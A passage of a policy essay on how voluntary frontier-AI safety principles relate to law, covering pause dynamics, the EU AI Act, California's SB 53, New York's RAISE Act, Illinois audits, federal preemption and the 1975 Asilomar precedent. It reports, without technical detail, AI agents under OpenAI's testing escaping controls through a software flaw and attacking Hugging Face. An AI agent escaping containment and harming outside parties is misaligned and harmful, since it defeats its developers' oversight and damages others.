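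OpenAI probably paused because carrying on had become more dangerous for OpenAI itself. In the game, that danger is like a penalty large enough to make holding back worthwhile whatever the rival does. Trust in competitors does not explain the pause very well. Anthropic had said in August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's pause with Meta's haste.

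One company's restraint can still encourage another's. After OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic should release no new top model before the end of the year unless OpenAI upgraded its own or somebody else caught up. Anthropic paused such releases on 30 November, though it is unclear whether OpenAI's example influenced the decision. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit but thinks a private company should not make such decisions. That is a fair worry, since a voluntary pause is easy to reverse.

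### Are principles just ethics washing?

Luke Munn's *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022) argues that ethical principles are meaningless, because people can interpret them as they like; isolated, because the industry and the education of engineers largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. Munn also considers them a dangerous distraction that takes money and effort away from more useful work, such as auditing AI systems and addressing the injustices surrounding those systems.

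This criticism applies even if a company's ethics staff sincerely believe in their principles, because they might still help persuade a legislature that it can wait. In the prisoner's dilemma, that would be worse than having no principles, because it would delay a sufficient penalty, the only thing that could change the companies' behaviour.

Björn Lundgren argued against Munn in *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023) that guidelines can be flawed without being useless. A principle that doesn't settle every case can still rule out some options, and rules with penalties can be based on a principle that has none. Munn's point about wasted effort also depends on what people would otherwise have done. The diplomats and policy staff who write most declarations would probably not have spent their time auditing models instead.

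Lundgren's defence is persuasive against the claim that principles in general are useless, but it doesn't show that any particular list is useful. It is also weaker when a company cites its principles as a reason not to be regulated.

Ethics washing also harms companies that mean what they say. Suppose that half of all developers would really hold back an unsafe model, and that every developer publishes a principle promising to do so. Companies can't tell from the principle who is sincere, so each still gives its rival a 50% chance of holding back. This is below the two thirds needed in the stag hunt, so everyone ships. Suppose instead that all the sincere developers also let in independent evaluators, but only a quarter of the others do, because the evaluators might expose them. A developer that has let them in is then 80% likely to hold back, which is high enough for a rival to do the same.

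## How do principles become law?

The promise to publish a safety framework is the clearest case of soft law on frontier AI becoming law backed by fines. Companies first made this promise jointly in Seoul in May 2024, and those that broke it risked little more than embarrassment. Since January 2026, California has been able to seek a penalty from a large developer that publishes no framework or doesn't follow its own.

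| Text | Covers | Must publish or report | Highest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitments | Companies that chose to sign | A safety framework | None | Deadline of February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | General-purpose models, with the strictest duties normally above 10²⁵ training operations | Risk assessments and serious incidents, mostly to the regulator | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
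| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | A framework, and a report on each new model; critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | January 2027 |
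| Illinois's SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $3 million | Mostly January 2028 |

### From a promise to a duty

EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, so the Seoul Commitments cannot have prompted it. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. It contains much less detail on how a company should organise this work.

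The code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025, fills the gap with a document much like a Seoul framework. A company that signs the code sets out its risk thresholds, tests and safeguards in this document and sends it to the AI Office. It has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

The EU AI Act imposes legal duties on developers and leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Commission can fine signatories and non-signatories alike, and it must take a signatory's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

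California's legislature built on what companies were already doing. It found, in the text of the law (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), that the main developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. A large developer must therefore "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

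"Comply with" is the important addition, because a company can now face a $1 million penalty for breaking its own commitments. The company still writes those commitments, and it may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore have allowed the revisions that Anthropic and OpenAI made to their pledges. It also gives companies another reason to keep their promises vague.

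New York's legislature repeated California's finding almost word for word, and Governor Kathy Hochul said the RAISE Act "builds on California's recently adopted framework", according to the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. The two laws differ slightly. A Californian framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, whereas the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a New York framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A new office in the state's financial regulator will supervise the law, write further rules and charge large developers for the office's costs. The office has already opened a registration portal, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

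In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits of developers' safety practices, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. A company could pass an audit with a weak framework if it covered every subject the law requires.

The strongest promise made at Seoul was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks could not be reduced enough. It has had less success in the United States. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that banned developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version has no such ban, and neither do the laws in California and Illinois. A developer in these states must stop only if its own framework requires it. The EU code includes the promise. Signatories may continue developing or selling a model only if they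 judge its systemic risks acceptable, and a regulator can challenge that judgement.

### The first tests in California

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times. To satisfy the law, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, which promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

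OpenAI replied that it was "confident" of its compliance. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. But that framework does not treat loss of control as a separate category, so the older tests don't fully replace the missing ones. Even a rule that a company writes for itself can help outsiders. In this case, The Midas Project only had to look for a number that OpenAI had promised to assign, without arguing about how dangerous Astra was.

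The possible fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a Californian fine of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, would be $600 million, or 11 days of revenue. A public finding that it had broken the law would probably hurt a rich company more than the Californian fine itself.

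SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Most of the law's "critical safety incidents" involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The attack caused no harm on that scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test meant to provoke such deception. The agents got round OpenAI's controls, but they escaped by using a software flaw, which is not obviously deception.

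California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made two claims under older, broader law when he sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. One is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. The other is that unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The state is also seeking court orders, which could matter more than the money if they changed how OpenAI tests its models.

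Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Dumfries House drafters would apply this standard of foreseeability to developers and deployers. OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which the attorney general cites, make it harder for the company to say that nobody could have expected one. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. No court has ruled on the claims.

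### Europe's planned investigations

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, and impose fines.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's hacking incidents before they became public, officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission sent both companies formal requests for information in October. It received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, and wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how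 the two developers have changed their risk assessments.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not apply to a model still in internal tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and a model's escape does not fit that definition well.

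A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a middle position. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission could therefore act after an escape but would have little influence over the containment meant to prevent it.

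Other arguments for applying the Act are stronger. Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, and that word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. A company could answer that the duty begins at release and then covers the model's earlier development. But CBS News reported that only one of the two models OpenAI was testing in July had not been released to the public, so the exemption is harder to claim for the other.

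OpenAI could also object that the attack took place before 2 August, when the Commission's power to impose fines began. But the duties already applied, and the Commission is asking about safeguards that the companies still use. The outcome will probably matter well beyond these two cases, because many of the risks that worry Amodei and AISI arise inside companies before any release.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

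Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting SB 53.

The first major attempt to block state AI laws failed in the summer of 2025. Senator Ted Cruz proposed barring states from enforcing such laws for ten years, and 99 senators voted the proposal down, according to Butler's *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to legislate, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*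 (2026).

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but pressure can still affect one. The Justice Department and Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's law on the use of AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) adds that the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's original one.

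The most serious proposal in Congress comes from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI for three years. In return, large developers would have had to publish and follow a safety framework. Licensed auditors would have checked them every six months, and penalties would have reached up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Even politicians who wanted to suspend state law accepted the duty that began as a promise in Seoul, and they proposed a much larger penalty for breaching it.

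Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. In November Trahan proposed changing it so that federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive, which Amodei also wants. It's unclear who would decide whether a state's law was stricter if, for example, it demanded faster incident reports but fewer audits.

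Supporters of a single national rule reasonably argue that fifty definitions of the same incident would take up companies' time without making anyone safer. So far, though, the three frontier laws use the same thresholds, and New York copied several of California's definitions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, making the main objection to a long freeze on state AI laws: "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

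According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That makes a broad freeze on state law less likely, but Democrats will not have the two-thirds majority in each house that they would need to pass a strict federal law over Trump's veto.

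### Definitions, treaties and resolutions

A voluntary text can also affect the law through its definitions. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to mean, roughly, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The EU used nearly the same definition in the AI Act, and the Council of Europe used it in its convention. California and New York adapted it for their definition of an AI model. The OECD's definition therefore affects which companies have legal duties, even though its principles are not binding on them. Legislators probably borrowed the definition so readily because it favoured nobody in particular and let them avoid arguing over a new one.

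The Council of Europe's convention, once in force, would require governments to turn its principles into national measures and to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban. The treaty would affect developers only through those measures, and so far it has added no duties for them.

A California resolution endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles without creating any duties. SB 53 also begins with findings about what developers ought to do, but later sections define a violation, set a penalty and authorise the attorney general to sue.

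### The first Asilomar rules

The 1975 Asilomar conference shows how scientists' principles can gain force without a statute. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. At Asilomar the following February, scientists agreed that most of this work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment.

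In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines. Institutions that received its money for such work had to follow them and set up committees to review risky experiments. The NIH could withdraw grants for violations. Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal funding after trying gene therapy on two patients in 1980 without the required approval.

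This worked because most of the researchers depended on one public funder. Companies that used their own money could legally ignore the guidelines, although many said they would follow them. Frontier AI developers are in the same position as those companies. Threatening to withdraw a research grant would put little pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI. Together they were linked to half of the $366 billion in venture capital that California's AI industry attracted in 2026, according to the August report that the Los Angeles Times cited in its article on the lawsuit.

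Governments control things that developers want, such as public contracts and access to a large market. The EU uses market access as leverage. The US government has used funding as leverage too, but the condition that Trump's order puts on broadband money presses states to regulate AI less.

### Do voluntary texts delay law?

Critics argue that voluntary texts delay law because they let legislators believe that somebody is already dealing with the problem. Some of the best evidence comes from genetic engineering. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, many of which would have extended the NIH's rules to private laboratories, and passed none. Scientists had lobbied against the bills and could point to existing guidelines that seemed to work. But fears about the research were also fading, so the guidelines may be only part of the reason the bills failed.

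The White House commitments of 2023 are a second example, because Congress had passed no equivalent law more than three years later. But the Trump administration is hostile to regulation, which explains much of that, and it would probably have opposed such a law even without the commitments.

State legislation is evidence against the critics. California made safety frameworks compulsory about seven months after the Seoul deadline, and New York and Illinois passed similar laws within a year and a half of that deadline. Legislators in California and New York cited the voluntary frameworks in arguing for legislation. The frameworks showed that companies could do what the law would require, but differences between them suggested that not every company would do it voluntarily.

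Voluntary practice can also reduce opposition to legislation. A company that already publishes a framework loses little if the law requires one, and gains if its rivals have to publish one too. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026). TechNet, a lobby group of technology executives, still objected to the bill's audits because no national standards existed for them.

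OpenAI's support for stricter rules in California seems to owe more to events than to principles. In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's longest delay followed a veto and had little to do with voluntary texts. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom rejected SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 follows their recommendations, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting approach as trusting companies to design their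 own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. Tino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the paper, later joined Anthropic and represented the company at Dumfries House.

The critics have a stronger case if they argue that voluntary texts weaken law. According to another analysis for the California Assembly, legislators removed independent audits from SB 53 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's list of changes. The remaining rules were close to what the leading companies were already doing, and a lobbyist can more easily accept a rule that describes a client's current practice than one that would change it.

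That still does not prove the voluntary frameworks caused the weakening. Four months after the Seoul deadline, New York's legislature voted to ban the deployment of unreasonably risky models, so the frameworks had evidently not satisfied its members. The ban disappeared only after the governor negotiated amendments with legislators, a process that Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes. Illinois has since adopted the audits that California dropped, although few frontier developers had promised to commission them.
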